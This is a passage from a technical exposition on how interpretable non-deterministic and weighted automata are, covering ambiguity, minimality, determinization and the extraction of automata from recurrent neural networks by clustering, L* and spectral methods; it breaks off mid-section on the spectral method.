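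Ambiguity can therefore matter more than the number of states. The 21-state machine for "the twentieth symbol from the end is a" has one accepting path for each string it accepts, while the two-state machine above has more than a million accepting paths for every string of 20 symbols. A reader can merge these paths to check whether the machine accepts a string, but to explain why it accepts, they have more than a million paths to choose from. If the paths carried weights, all of them would contribute to the result.

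High ambiguity also makes machines harder to compare. A computer can check in polynomial time whether two deterministic machines, or two unambiguous ones, accept the same strings. Drabik and colleagues note that the problem is PSPACE-complete for non-deterministic machines in general, which means that no fast method is known and most computer scientists expect none to exist. The equivalence check on the 3,410-state printer controller relied on deterministic models, and it might not be feasible for a non-deterministic machine of that size.

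If every state lies on some accepting path, two patterns in the drawing indicate high ambiguity. Ambiguity has no fixed limit if the same string can lead from a state p back to p, from p to a different state q, and from q back to q. It is exponential if a state has two different cycles for the same string. Droste and Kuske's machine has the first pattern for the string b, which labels a loop on p1, a step from p1 to p2, and a loop on p2. The third-from-the-end machine has neither pattern because its only loops are on state 0. A reader can spot short cases like these by eye, and an algorithm can find long ones in quadratic or cubic time.

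A machine with low ambiguity can still be hard to trace. The third-from-the-end machine has at most one accepting path, but every a in the string starts another attempt that the reader has to follow until it fails. *Ambiguity and Communication* (2009) notes that, in general, the number of computations, including failed ones, can grow with the input even in an unambiguous machine. The two-state machine with 2^m accepting paths is easy to trace despite its high ambiguity, because a reader can stay in one state throughout and always get the right answer. Kuperberg and Majumdar conclude from examples of both kinds that width and ambiguity vary independently.

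### One minimal machine or many

A reader who tries to say what a state stands for needs some assurance that the state reflects the rule and is not an accident of how someone built the machine. Deterministic automata provide this. Put two prefixes in the same group if every continuation has the same result after both. The smallest deterministic machine has exactly one state for each group, so any two smallest machines for a rule are identical except for the names of their states. In the third-from-the-end example, bab and aabab belong to the same group because their last three symbols agree, and the eight groups are the eight rows of the table above. (Droste and Kuske show that this uniqueness can fail once transitions carry weights.)

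The smallest non-deterministic machines that accept the same set of strings can have different transitions. *Minimization of Automata* (2010) gives the example of strings that end in *a*. Two states are enough to accept these strings. State 0 loops on every symbol and also leads to the final state 1 on *a*. Adding a loop on *a* to state 1 gives a different machine that accepts the same strings.

For the n-th-from-the-end rules, many equally small machines accept the same strings. In the four-state machine above, adding a transition from state 1, 2 or 3 back to state 0 on either symbol does not change which strings are accepted, because a path in state 0 may have read anything so far. The same is true of adding a transition from state 1, 2 or 3 to state 1 on a, because state 1 requires only that the last symbol was a. Including or omitting each of these nine transitions gives 2^9 = 512 different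 machines. All of them have four states, the fewest possible for a non-deterministic machine for this rule.

So an arrow in a non-deterministic machine may have no effect. People draw such arrows too. In *Non-determinism in CS High-School Curricula*, Armoni and Gal-Ezer (2003) found them in many students' automata, most often as a loop on the start state, and took them as a sign that the students only partly understood non-determinism.

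A smallest non-deterministic machine is also hard to find. The problem is NP-hard even for a one-symbol alphabet, and *Minimization of Automata* reports that getting close to the smallest size is intractable too.

Researchers have tried to restore uniqueness by allowing only certain kinds of non-deterministic machine. *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) lists four of the better-known competing proposals. One uses *residual automata*, in which each state must stand for the complete set of continuations that the rule allows after some prefix. According to *A Quasiorder-based Perspective on Residual Automata* (2020), every rule that a finite automaton can express has a unique smallest residual automaton, which is sometimes exponentially smaller than the smallest deterministic one.

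Making the automaton unique can also make it more cluttered. For the third-from-the-end rule, the unique residual automaton is the four-state machine with all nine optional transitions added. This standard choice has 16 transitions instead of seven, the most of any of the 512 versions.

### The case for the non-deterministic machine

Someone who wants to know what rule a machine follows will often do better with the non-deterministic one, even though the deterministic one has so far looked easier on everything except size. A reader can get the rule almost directly from the four-state drawing: anything, then an a, then two more symbols. The eight-state version accepts the same strings, but the reader has to notice that its states track the last three symbols and that the final states are those where the first of the three is a. Hardly anyone would find the rule "the tenth symbol from the end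 is a" by looking at a deterministic machine with 1,024 states.

Non-determinism also allows the parts of a rule to be represented separately. Armoni and Gal-Ezer gave 339 Israeli high-school students a rule with two alternatives: a string over {a, b, c} either ends in bc, or has a first part containing ba and a second part containing ab. A non-deterministic machine can have one branch for each alternative, whereas a deterministic machine has to keep checking for bc while it looks for ba and then ab, so its states combine the two conditions.

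Armoni and Gal-Ezer count 7 states and 9 transitions for the non-deterministic solution and 8 states and 24 transitions for the deterministic one. This exaggerates the difference, because they count a loop for all three symbols as one transition in the non-deterministic machine but count each symbol separately in the deterministic one. If each symbol is counted separately in both, the non-deterministic machine has 15 transitions. It is still simpler, and its two branches match the two halves of the rule.

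In spite of this, 171 students took a deterministic approach and 168 a non-deterministic one. Rough drafts show that some students started with a non-deterministic machine that needed only small repairs, then switched to a deterministic one. The teacher seems to have made a difference. In the classes of three of the 11 teachers, about 70% to 90% of students chose non-determinism, while in those of three others, about 60% to 85% chose the deterministic approach. Part of the difficulty may therefore be unfamiliarity, which training could reduce. The study is only indirect evidence about reading, though, because the students were designing machines and the analysis did not take into account whether their answers were correct.

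A non-deterministic path can explain a single result better than a deterministic one. Cuartas Granada and colleagues point out that a traced path, even in a deterministic machine, does not isolate the symbols responsible for the outcome. When the deterministic machine reads abaab, it moves through {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 2}, {0, 1, 3}, {0, 1, 2} and {0, 2, 3}, but these states don't show which symbol mattered. The accepting path in the four-state machine leaves state 0 on that symbol. This works because the machine is unambiguous and its drawing follows the rule closely. A tangled non-deterministic machine with many accepting paths would not have this advantage.

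### Which form suits which task

A string is easier to trace through a deterministic machine, as long as the reader can find the right row or arrow, and the advantage is greatest for rejected strings. The non-deterministic machine is better if the reader is given an accepting path and only has to check it.

States are also safer to interpret in a deterministic machine. The current state holds everything about the past that matters, and in a smallest machine no state is redundant. States of a non-deterministic machine can have simpler meanings, though. In the third-from-the-end machine, a path can be in state 2 exactly when the second-to-last symbol was a. Three facts of this kind combine to give the eight deterministic states, so a reader can learn three meanings instead of eight, but must combine them to know the machine's full situation.

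A non-deterministic automaton often describes the whole function more clearly than a deterministic one, especially when the rule depends on something near the end of the string or consists of several alternatives. It loses this advantage if it has many redundant arrows.

Which machine's behaviour is easier to predict after a change depends on the change. Turning "third from the end" into "fourth from the end" adds one state and two transitions to the non-deterministic machine, but takes the deterministic machine from eight states to 16. To reverse the rule, so that the machine accepts exactly the strings it used to reject, it is enough to swap the final and non-final states of the deterministic machine. The same swap in the non-deterministic machine makes state 0 final, and since a path can always stay in state 0, the machine then accepts every string.

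## What do numerical weights add to the difficulty?

Without its weights, the two-state example by Eyraud and Ayache is easy to understand because it accepts every string except the empty one. The subset construction finishes after three sets, {q0}, {q1} and {q0, q1}. With the weights, knowing which states are possible is not enough. After any string of a's, a path could be in either state, but the balance of weight between them depends on the number of a's.

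An unweighted automaton has finitely many sets of states, so someone could in principle list them all. A weighted automaton may have infinitely many forward vectors, which is why Eyraud and Ayache stress that its state space is potentially infinite, unlike that of an ordinary deterministic automaton.

### Forward vectors that never repeat

Strings of a's are enough to show this in the two-state example:

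| String | Forward vector | Second entry divided by first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | [1/2, 1/6] | 1/3 |
| aa | [1/4, 1/8] | 1/2 |
| aaa | [1/8, 7/96] | 7/12 |
| aaaa | [1/16, 5/128] | 5/8 |

Each further *a* turns a ratio *r* into 1/3 + *r*/2. This halves the ratio's distance from 2/3, so the ratio approaches 2/3 but never reaches it or repeats a value.

A deterministic weighted automaton can account for the shrinking of the vector, because it multiplies by a weight at every step. But it can store the ratio only in its states, and it would need infinitely many of them. Suppose a deterministic machine with N states computed the same function. After reading a string of a's, it has multiplied some weights together and is in one state. The product scales the weights of all continuations equally. So if we divide the weight of the string with a b added at the end by the weight of the string itself,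 the quotient depends only on the current state and can take at most N values. In the two-state example, the quotient is 5/4 after a, 11/12 after aa and 23/28 after aaa, and it is different for every number of a's, so no finite N is enough.

Bell and Smertnig (2022), in *Computing the linear hull*, give a general test for whether an automaton that adds and multiplies has a deterministic equivalent. An automaton with the fewest possible states has one exactly when its forward vectors, drawn as arrows from the origin, all lie on finitely many lines. They also prove that a computer can decide whether a deterministic equivalent exists and build it if it does. This settled a problem posed in a 2006 survey.

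Even when a deterministic equivalent exists, it can be enormous. Bell and Smertnig describe machines with d states in which each symbol only rearranges the weights and flips some of their signs. If the start weights are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to d, two symbols are enough to reach every arrangement, and the vectors lie on 2^(d−1) × d! lines. A deterministic machine needs a state for each line:

| States in the original | Most sets in the subset construction | Lines |
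| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,920 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,857,945,600 |

The test may also be slow. Bell and Smertnig give no bound on its running time, and *Factoring through monomial representations* (2024), which studies related questions, describes its own algorithms as presumably not practical. The problem is easier for polynomially ambiguous automata, for which *Pumping-Like Results for Copyless Cost Register Automata and Polynomially Ambiguous Weighted Automata* (2025) reports that polynomial memory is enough. The two-state example is not polynomially ambiguous, because q1 has two different cycles for bb.

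Weights also add work at each step. If an n-state machine has every possible transition, each symbol takes n² multiplications. For ten states and a string of ten symbols, that is 1,000 multiplications, compared with about ten in a deterministic weighted machine.

### Belief states

In a probabilistic automaton, people can interpret the forward vector by dividing it by its sum. The result gives the probability that an observer who knows the machine and sees the symbols, but not the states, should assign to each state. This distribution is called a *belief state*, and researchers have also looked for belief states inside transformers. In the two-state example, the belief state is [3/4, 1/4] after a and [2/3, 1/3] after aa, and it approaches [3/5, 2/5] as the number of a's grows.

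Eyraud and Ayache say that hidden Markov models differ "in some sense" from weighted automata because they have a finite set of states. This holds for the hidden process, which is in one state at a time, but not for the beliefs of someone trying to predict it, which can take infinitely many values. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, credit David Blackwell with establishing this in the 1950s, and note that a finite hidden Markov chain generically has an infinite set of belief states. In one of their examples, with two states and two symbols, the possible beliefs form a Cantor set, the fractal left after removing the middle third of a line, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on.

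Belief states also show why the standard determinization method fails on the two-state example. The method, which *Statistical Natural Language Processing* (2004) describes, extends the subset construction by giving each state in a set a *residual weight*. For a probabilistic automaton, these weights are the observer's beliefs. The method creates the state {q0: 3/4, q1: 1/4} for the string a, then {q0: 2/3, q1: 1/3} for aa, and keeps creating new states forever.

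The infinite number of cases matters less if the reader only wants approximate predictions. The chance that the next symbol is b is 3/8 after a and 7/18 after aa, and approaches 2/5 as more a's follow. These chances all lie between 0.375 and 0.4, so a reader could treat every string of a's as one case and be nearly right.

### States without a fixed meaning

Someone who can't follow every forward vector might still hope to learn what each state stands for. Here are two machines that count the a's in a string. In both, reading b changes nothing, so Mb is the identity matrix.

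| | Start weights | Ma, row by row | End weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First machine | [1, 0] | [1, 1], [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Second machine | [0, 1] | [0, −1], [1, 2] | [1, 0] |

For the string aa, the first machine's forward vector goes from [1, 0] to [1, 1] to [1, 2], and its end weights select the 2. The second machine's forward vector goes from [0, 1] to [1, 2] to [2, 3], and its end weights also select the 2.

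The first machine is the counting machine by Droste and Kuske with the letters swapped. Its states are easy to explain, since each path moves from state 1 to state 2 on the a that it counts. In the second machine, the weight on state 1 is the number of a's so far, and the weight on state 2 is one more. This is simple enough once someone points it out but hard to see from the arrows, one of which has weight −1.

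A *change of basis* turns the first machine into the second. Let Q be the matrix with rows [0, 1] and [1, 1], whose inverse Q⁻¹ has rows [−1, 1] and [1, 0]. Then:

- the new start weights are [1, 0] × Q = [0, 1]
- the new Ma is Q⁻¹ × Ma × Q, with rows [0, −1] and [1, 2]
- the new end weights are Q⁻¹ times the column [0, 1], which gives [1, 0]

The function stays the same because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel between one step and the next. *Singular Value Automata and Approximate Minimization* (Balle, Panangaden and Precup, 2017) explains that any other invertible matrix would also work. Every function of this kind therefore has infinitely many equivalent machines. If Q has rows [1, 2] and [3, 5], the two states hold 3n + 1 and 5n + 2 after n a's, and the machine gets n by doubling the first number and subtracting the second. Its transition weights for a are −14, −25, 9 and 16, from which few people would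 guess that it counts a's.

All three machines have two states, the fewest possible for this function, so minimal size does not guarantee readability. It also does not settle what the states mean, as it does for deterministic machines that only accept or reject. Deterministic weighted machines keep most of this advantage. According to *Statistical Natural Language Processing*, the smallest ones for a given function all have the same drawing and differ only in how the weights are spread along each path. Among non-deterministic weighted machines, even the arrows can differ. The first counting machine has a loop on state 1, but in the second that loop has weight 0, so it is effectively absent.

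The counting function has no deterministic equivalent either. *Determinisation and Unambiguisation of Polynomially-Ambiguous Rational Weighted Automata* (2023) points out that a machine with at most one accepting path per string can only output products of its weights. If the weights are fractions, only finitely many primes divide their numerators, but a machine that counts a's has to output every prime.

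Agreeing on a standard basis could avoid the ambiguity. Balle and colleagues propose the *singular value automaton*. They derive it from a standard factorization of the Hankel matrix, the table whose entry for prefix u and suffix v is the value of the string uv. This automaton exists whenever the squares of the function's values have a finite sum, which is true of every probability distribution over strings. If the singular values in this factorization are all different, the automaton is unique apart from some signs.

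A standard basis makes machines easier to compare, but the states may still be hard to interpret. In a singular value automaton, multiplying the weights on two different states after each prefix and summing over all prefixes must give 0. Without negative weights, this is possible only if no prefix puts weight on both states. The forward vectors would then lie on finitely many lines, so the automaton would have a deterministic equivalent. The two-state probabilistic example has none, so its singular value automaton must have a state whose weight is positive after some prefixes and negative after others. That weight can't be the probability of an event. Spectral extraction, which Eyraud and Ayache use to imitate neural networks, also builds its machine by factorizing a Hankel matrix, and nothing in the method makes a readable basis more likely.

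### When paths cancel

In a machine without negative weights, each path contributes a share of the total. In the two-state example, one path contributes four fifths of the weight of ab, which is a reasonable explanation of the result. Such shares no longer make sense when weights can be negative.

The second counting machine shows how quickly this happens. For aaa, two paths have non-zero weight. The path that stays in state 2 until the last symbol has weight 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. The other visits state 1 on the way and has weight 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1, so the sum is 3. For a string of ten a's:

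| | First machine | Second machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paths with non-zero weight | 10 | 55 |
| Sum of positive paths | 10 | 1,194 |
| Sum of negative paths | 0 | −1,184 |
| Weight of the string | 10 | 10 |

In the second machine, the heaviest path that doesn't visit state 1 before the end has weight 512, about 51 times the answer. Citing this path as the reason for the answer would be misleading, because adding the other paths cancels most of its contribution.

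A large weight on an arrow may matter little, because the paths through it can cancel. Suppose an arrow of weight 1,000 leads to a state with two arrows for the next symbol, of weights 1 and −0.999, and that both lead to states with end weight 1. The paths through the large arrow contribute 1,000 and −999, or 1 in total. If the two arrows had weights 1 and −1, the total would be 0. Someone who looks for the largest weights would focus on the wrong part of the machine.

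The sign of an arrow's weight can mislead too. Balle and colleagues give a two-state machine in which the four paths for the string ba have weights 6, 4, 30 and 20. All four are positive because each path includes two negative weights, which multiply to a positive.

Cancellation also makes it harder to predict the effect of a change to the machine. In the second counting machine, raising the weight of the loop at state 2 by 5%, from 2 to 2.1, raises the answer for ten a's from 10 to about 36. In the first machine, no 5% increase in a single weight raises the answer above 12.6. Although both machines compute the same function, a reader could roughly guess the effect of such a change in the first but would probably be far off in the second.

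### What the restriction to probabilities costs

Requiring the weights to be probabilities removes these problems. No path can cancel another, and a state can stand for a hidden cause. In a model of a patient's daily symptoms, one state might mean "infected" and another "recovering", and the forward vector would show how likely each is given the symptoms so far. A learned state may not match anything real, but the reader at least knows what kind of thing it could represent.

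The restriction also rules out most changes of basis. In the two-state example, the only one it allows is swapping the names of the states. Rescaling a state means multiplying the weights that lead into it by a positive number and dividing those that lead out of it by the same number, but then the weights no longer sum to 1. Any change of basis that does more than rescale and rename the states makes at least one weight negative. Other functions may leave more freedom, but far less than the unlimited choice that real weights allow.

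Requiring weights to be non-negative makes some probability distributions impossible to represent with finitely many states. The usual example is the *probability clock*. *Learning Hidden Quantum Markov Models* (2017) describes a version in which the chance of producing an a rises and falls periodically with the number of a's just before it. A few states are enough if weights can be negative, because the matrix for a can then rotate the forward vector a little at every step. With only non-negative weights, repeating the same symbol moves the vector towards a fixed direction, or at most into a cycle that repeats after a whole number of steps. *Expressiveness and Learning of Hidden Quantum Markov Models* (2019) credits Herbert Jaeger with showing in 2000 that a hidden Markov model would need infinitely many states to reproduce such a clock exactly. A finite model could approximate it with a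 ring of states, one for each step of the cycle, but a better approximation would generally need more states.

*Expressiveness and Learning of Hidden Quantum Markov Models* explains that there is no general way to tell whether a learned machine with unrestricted weights will give some string a negative "probability". Some extracted automata do produce negative outputs. For a human reader, it may be worth accepting a larger machine, or a slightly worse match, to get states that mean something.

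### Keeping the smallest total

In a (min,+) automaton, a string's value is the smallest total weight among its paths, so nothing cancels and one path with that total explains the result. But these automata can also need unlimited memory.

Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald (2025), in *Determinization of Min-Plus Weighted Automata is Decidable*, use the example of a machine that returns the number of a's or the number of b's, whichever is smaller. For aab, the two running totals go from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1). A deterministic machine that outputs the smaller total as it goes must still store the gap between the two. After n a's the gap is n, and n + 1 b's would make the larger total the smaller one. The machine therefore has to store the gap however large it gets, which takes infinitely many states.

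In general, a deterministic equivalent exists exactly when there is some limit B such that a path whose weight is more than B above the lowest can never become the lowest-weight path later. *Statistical Natural Language Processing* gives an example in which changing one weight determines whether an equivalent exists. Reading a leads to state 1 with weight 1 or to state 2 with weight 2. Both states have a loop on b with weight 3, but state 1 can finish only on c and state 2 only on d. The difference between the two paths' weights is always 1, and a deterministic machine with three states is enough. If the loop at state 2 has weight 4 instead, the difference grows with every b, and no deterministic machine can compute the function.

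Since the 1990s, researchers had tried to find an algorithm that applies this test to every (min,+) automaton, but they had succeeded only for automata with limited ambiguity. In 2025, Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald proved that a general algorithm exists, though their proof gave no limit on its running time. Almagor and colleagues found the first such limit in 2026. It is *primitive recursive*, meaning that a program can compute it using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Such a limit still allows running times far beyond exponential.

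Two other results mark out what remains hard:

- For an alphabet with one symbol, Almagor, Jecker and colleagues (2026), in *Representing One Letter Weighted Automata over the Tropical Semiring*, show that the problem is coNP-complete. There is always a short proof when no deterministic equivalent exists, but probably no fast way to find it.
- Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald, in *Unambiguisability and Register Minimisation of Min-Plus Models*, consider how many running totals a machine needs to keep at once. No algorithm can decide in general whether a machine that keeps seven could manage with fewer.

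The second result matters for readability because the number of totals is the number of things a person has to track. The corresponding question is decidable for automata that add and multiply. These automata are also easier to compare, because a computer can check in polynomial time whether two of them compute the same function, while no algorithm can do this in general for (min,+) automata.

### How often determinization works in practice

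These results concern the worst case, but people who use weighted automata for speech and text have had much better experiences. Aminof, Kupferman and Lampert report in *Rigorous Approximated Determinization of Weighted Automata* that determinization is "remarkably successful" in practice and that the resulting machines are no bigger than the originals. According to *Statistical Natural Language Processing*, the exponential growth does not occur for many automata used in large-vocabulary speech recognition.

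Gorman and Allauzen (2022), in *A\*, shortest string decoding for non-idempotent semirings*, searched 700 word lattices from Google Voice Search for the best transcription. A word lattice is an automaton that holds a speech recognizer's candidate transcriptions of one recording, with a weight for each. The full deterministic machine sometimes grew to more than 100,000 states, but their program built states only when the search reached them, and in such cases it needed only hundreds. A person who works out the forward vectors for one string by hand does much the same thing, and can also ignore the rest of the deterministic machine.

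This is good evidence for speech recognition but weaker evidence for automata extracted from neural networks. A word lattice has no loops, so it contains finitely many strings and always has a deterministic equivalent. An automaton that imitates a network on strings of any length needs loops, and loops made the ratios and gaps above keep changing forever. The standard method also divides by the total weight at each step. That total can be 0 when positive and negative weights cancel, which can't happen with the non-negative weights used in speech recognition.

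When an exact deterministic machine is too big or doesn't exist, an approximate one may do. Aminof and colleagues give a method for (min,+) automata with non-negative weights that keeps every value between the true value and t times the true value, for a t that the user chooses. The approximate machine can be exponentially smaller, but a reader might lose information. In one of their examples, a machine gives a string the value 1 if its n-th symbol from the end is a, and t otherwise. Two states are enough for an approximation, while any deterministic machine with a tighter guarantee needs at least 2^n. The two-state machine gives every non-empty string the value t, so it is very easy to read, but a reader can't learn from it that the n-th symbol from the end matters.

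## How is a weighted automaton extracted from a neural network?

Most extraction methods were designed for *recurrent neural networks*, which read a string one symbol at a time. The network keeps a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, and after each symbol it computes a new hidden state from the old one and that symbol. A last step turns the hidden state into an output, which is "accept" or "reject" if the network classifies strings, and a probability for every possible next symbol, including an end symbol, if it is a language model. Multiplying the probabilities of each symbol in a string and of the end symbol gives the probability of the whole string. For ab, this is the chance that a comes first, times the chance that b follows a, times the chance that the string ends after ab.

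Eyraud and Ayache point out that a recurrent network is a state machine with infinitely many possible states. Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2019), in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, proved that weighted automata are equivalent to a special case, *linear second-order* recurrent networks, which update the hidden state only by multiplying it by a different matrix for each symbol. Each hidden unit in these networks corresponds to one state of the automaton, and the hidden state is the forward vector. Extraction therefore removes a network's non-linear functions and often reduces the number of units, but neither change gives a unit a meaning.

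There are three main families of method, and the second has three versions:

| Method | What it uses from the network | What sets the number of states | Deterministic? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clustering | Hidden states | A number of intervals or clusters, chosen in advance | Usually |
| Queries about acceptance | Outputs, plus hidden states to check the result | Differences found in the network's behaviour | Yes |
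| Queries about next-symbol probabilities | Outputs | Differences larger than a chosen tolerance | Yes |
| Queries about string weights | Outputs, plus hidden states to check the result | The rank of a table of outputs, up to a tolerance | No |
| Spectral method | Outputs | A rank chosen by the user | No |

### Clustering hidden states

The oldest approach treats hidden states that lie close together as a single state of the automaton. Eyraud and Ayache trace it to Giles and colleagues, who in 1992 extracted deterministic automata from networks that accept or reject strings. One version, *quantization*, cuts the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals, which divides the space of hidden states into boxes. The extraction then has four steps:

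1. Make the box that contains the network's initial hidden state the start state.
2. Feed the network each symbol from there, and draw an arrow to the box where the new hidden state lands.
3. Repeat this for every new box, using the first hidden state that reached it, until no new boxes appear.
4. Mark a box as final if the network accepts at that hidden state.

The automaton is deterministic because it uses one hidden state to represent each box. But another hidden state in the same box may move to a different box on the same symbol, and then the automaton follows the wrong path.

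The number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of units. With two intervals per unit, eight hidden units give 256 boxes and 50 units give about a quadrillion. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) tried extracting automata this way from networks that had learned simple rules, including some that need only ten states. The extraction did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and the unfinished automata often had more than 60,000 states.

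A clustering algorithm such as *k-means* keeps the automaton small. It collects the hidden states that occur while the network reads some data and sorts them into k groups, where the user chooses k. If k is too small, some groups mix hidden states that behave differently, and the method does not detect this. In practice, people run the extraction with several values of k and keep the automaton that looks best.

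Clustering can also produce weighted automata. Eyraud and Ayache describe a method that Lecorvé and Motlíček published in 2012 for speech recognition. It clusters each hidden state together with the last symbol read and relies heavily on rules specific to speech to stop the automaton from growing too large.

### Learning by queries

Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm L\* learns a deterministic automaton for an unknown rule without anyone having to choose the number of states. It uses the answers to two kinds of question. A *membership query* checks whether the rule accepts a given string. An *equivalence query* checks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the answer must include a *counterexample*, a string that the automaton gets wrong.

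L\* keeps a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. Each entry records whether the rule accepts the prefix followed by the suffix. If two prefixes have different rows, they must lead to different states, because some suffix has a different result after each. For the rule "the second symbol from the end is a", L\* can proceed like this:

1. The table starts with the empty string as its only prefix and its only suffix. The rule rejects the empty string, a and b, so their rows are the same. The first proposal is an automaton with one state that rejects everything.
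2. This is wrong for aa, so L\* adds the suffix a as a second column.
3. The row for the prefix a now differs from the row for the empty string, because the rule accepts aa but not a. The prefix a therefore gets its own state. Its extensions aa and ab have new rows too, and get one state each.
4. The rows for aaa, aab, aba and abb are all in the table already, so the table is *closed*. L\* proposes an automaton with four states, which is correct.

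| Prefix | Accepted as it is? | Accepted with a added? | On a, go to | On b, go to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (empty) | no | no | a | (empty) |
| a | no | yes | aa | ab |
| aa | yes | yes | aa | ab |
| ab | yes | no | a | (empty) |

The first two columns of answers also show the reader what distinguishes each state from the others. The states record the last two symbols. L\* always finds the smallest deterministic automaton for the rule, in time polynomial in its number of states.

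In 2018, Weiss and colleagues applied L\* to trained networks. Membership queries are easily answered by running the network on the string. Equivalence queries are harder. Eyraud and Ayache cite a proof that no algorithm can decide in general whether a recurrent network and a deterministic automaton are equivalent, so any practical test is approximate.

The test that Weiss and colleagues use builds a second, rougher automaton by clustering the network's hidden states. At first, all hidden states are in one cluster. The test then explores both automata in parallel and looks for two kinds of conflict:

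- The network and the L\* automaton disagree about a string. That string is a counterexample.
- Two strings reach the same cluster but different states of the L\* automaton. Because that automaton has no redundant states, some suffix separates the two states. The test adds this suffix to both strings and runs the network on them. If the L\* automaton is wrong about either string, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the cluster is too coarse, and the test splits it in two.

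The clusters are used only to find counterexamples. A badly drawn cluster can slow the search, but it can't add an unnecessary state, because L\* adds a state only when it finds strings that the network treats differently. This is an advantage over ordinary clustering for anyone who wants to interpret the states.

The test can still miss errors, because two automata may agree and both be wrong about the network. Starting with one cluster makes this more likely, so the first split divides the space along as many as ten hidden units. The search also starts with one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects. Testing random strings is simpler but rarely finds a mistake if the network accepts few strings. On two networks trained to recognize balanced parentheses, L\* learned nesting to a depth of eight with the cluster-based test, and only two or three with random strings.

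If a network has learned something irregular, the table keeps growing, sometimes to more than 30,000 states. Weiss and colleagues therefore set a time limit and keep the last automaton proposed.

### Adding probabilities and a tolerance

L\* can't handle a language model directly, because the network may give slightly different probabilities after every prefix. No two rows would then be equal, so the table would never close. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, made two changes to solve this problem.

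First, each entry holds the probability of the last symbol given everything before it. Whole-string probabilities would be close to zero for long strings, so rows for long prefixes would all look alike. Second, two rows count as equal if their corresponding entries differ by at most a *tolerance* t. In Eyraud and Ayache's two-state example, the next-symbol probabilities after a and after any longer string of a's count as equal with t = 0.1, so these prefixes need only one state.

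Because of the tolerance, equality no longer divides the prefixes into states. With t = 0.1, a probability of 0.30 counts as equal to 0.38, and 0.38 counts as equal to 0.46, but 0.30 and 0.46 are too far apart. The algorithm therefore splits groups of prefixes until every pair in a group is within the tolerance and all prefixes in a group move to the same group on each symbol. This can leave more states than necessary. A transition's weight is the average of the network's probabilities for the prefixes in the group, with likelier prefixes counting for more.

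To answer equivalence queries, this version samples up to 500 strings from the network and the automaton and compares the two models' next-symbol probabilities after every prefix. It doesn't need hidden states. If time runs out, the automaton is still within the tolerance on every prefix in the table, but not necessarily on other prefixes.

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on networks trained on three small languages generated by deterministic automata with nine, five and four states. It recovered all three machines. They also used ten problems from SPiCe, a competition in predicting the next symbol of a sequence. The table compares the results on five of these with the best spectral automaton, where an error means that the automaton and the network disagree about the most likely next symbol:

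| SPiCe problem | States, L\* version | Errors | States, spectral | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4,988 | 8% | 150 | 5% |
| 1 | 152 | 9% | 12 | 32% |
| 2 | 962 | 8% | 7 | 26% |
| 3 | 675 | 33% | 6 | 47% |
| 9 | 4,992 | 50% | 44 | 30% |

The sizes close to 5,000 mostly reflect the experimenters' limit of 5,000 prefixes, so they do not show how many states the networks needed. The tolerance t also matters a great deal. For problem 1, t = 0.1 gave an automaton with one state and 38% errors. Halving t and dropping two thresholds for ignoring unlikely strings gave the 152 states in the table.

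Weiss and colleagues argue that deterministic automata are easier to interpret than spectral ones. Strings are easier to trace through a deterministic automaton, but on problem 4, which has 33 symbols, theirs has 4,999 states and up to about 165,000 transitions. A much smaller non-deterministic automaton might make the whole function easier to understand, if its weights were interpretable.

### Queries that give a non-deterministic automaton

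*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2020) starts from a different extension of L\*, by Balle and Mohri. The table in this extension contains the weights of whole strings. A new row needs a new state only if it is not a *linear combination* of existing rows, meaning that it cannot be made by multiplying those rows by numbers and adding the results.

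The function that counts a's shows how this affects the transitions. With the empty string and a as suffixes, the row for the empty prefix is [0, 1], the row for a is [1, 2] and the row for aa is [2, 3]. The row for aa differs from the other two, but it equals twice the row for a minus the row for the empty prefix, so aa doesn't need its own state. The state for a has two transitions on a, one to itself with weight 2 and one to the state for the empty prefix with weight −1. The machine is therefore non-deterministic and has a negative weight, even though its outputs are counts and never negative.

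A real network's outputs are noisy, so almost every new row differs slightly from any combination of the old ones. Okudono and colleagues set a *rank tolerance* and ignore differences below it. A large tolerance gives a smaller automaton, but the algorithm may then ignore real counterexamples.

The equivalence test uses regression to learn a function that estimates the automaton's forward vector from the network's hidden state. It prioritizes strings whose estimated forward vectors are far from those it has already examined, and skips regions it has covered well. A string is a counterexample if the network's and automaton's outputs differ by at least 0.05. The search may never end by itself, so it also stops when the highest-priority string is longer than 20 symbols.

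The benefit of the regression is less clear. Okudono and colleagues trained networks to imitate random weighted automata and compared their regression-based test with a simple search through short strings. When the training strings were uniformly random, the simple search with the highest search limit was about as accurate as the regression-based test and took about as long. The regression-based test did better when the training data left out certain patterns, which is probably more realistic. With uniformly random training strings, the automata extracted for originals with 20 states and 15 symbols had 38 states on average.

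### The spectral method

The spectral method, which Ayache and colleagues adapted to networks in 2018, has no equivalence test. It fills one large table and computes all the weights from it. It relies on a theorem from the 1970s about the Hankel matrix, the prefix-by-suffix table of a function's values: *a weighted automaton with real weights can compute a function exactly when the rank of its Hankel matrix is finite, and that rank is the smallest number of states that any such automaton needs.*

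One half of the theorem is easy to see. Suppose an automaton has r states. The weight of uv is the forward vector after u, multiplied entry by entry with the weight that each state gives to the suffix v, and summed. So the Hankel matrix is the product of a matrix P, whose rows are the forward vectors, and a matrix S, whose columns are the weights for each suffix. P has only r columns, so the rank is at most r. The other half of the theorem works backwards, from a factorization to an automaton, and this is also how the extraction works:

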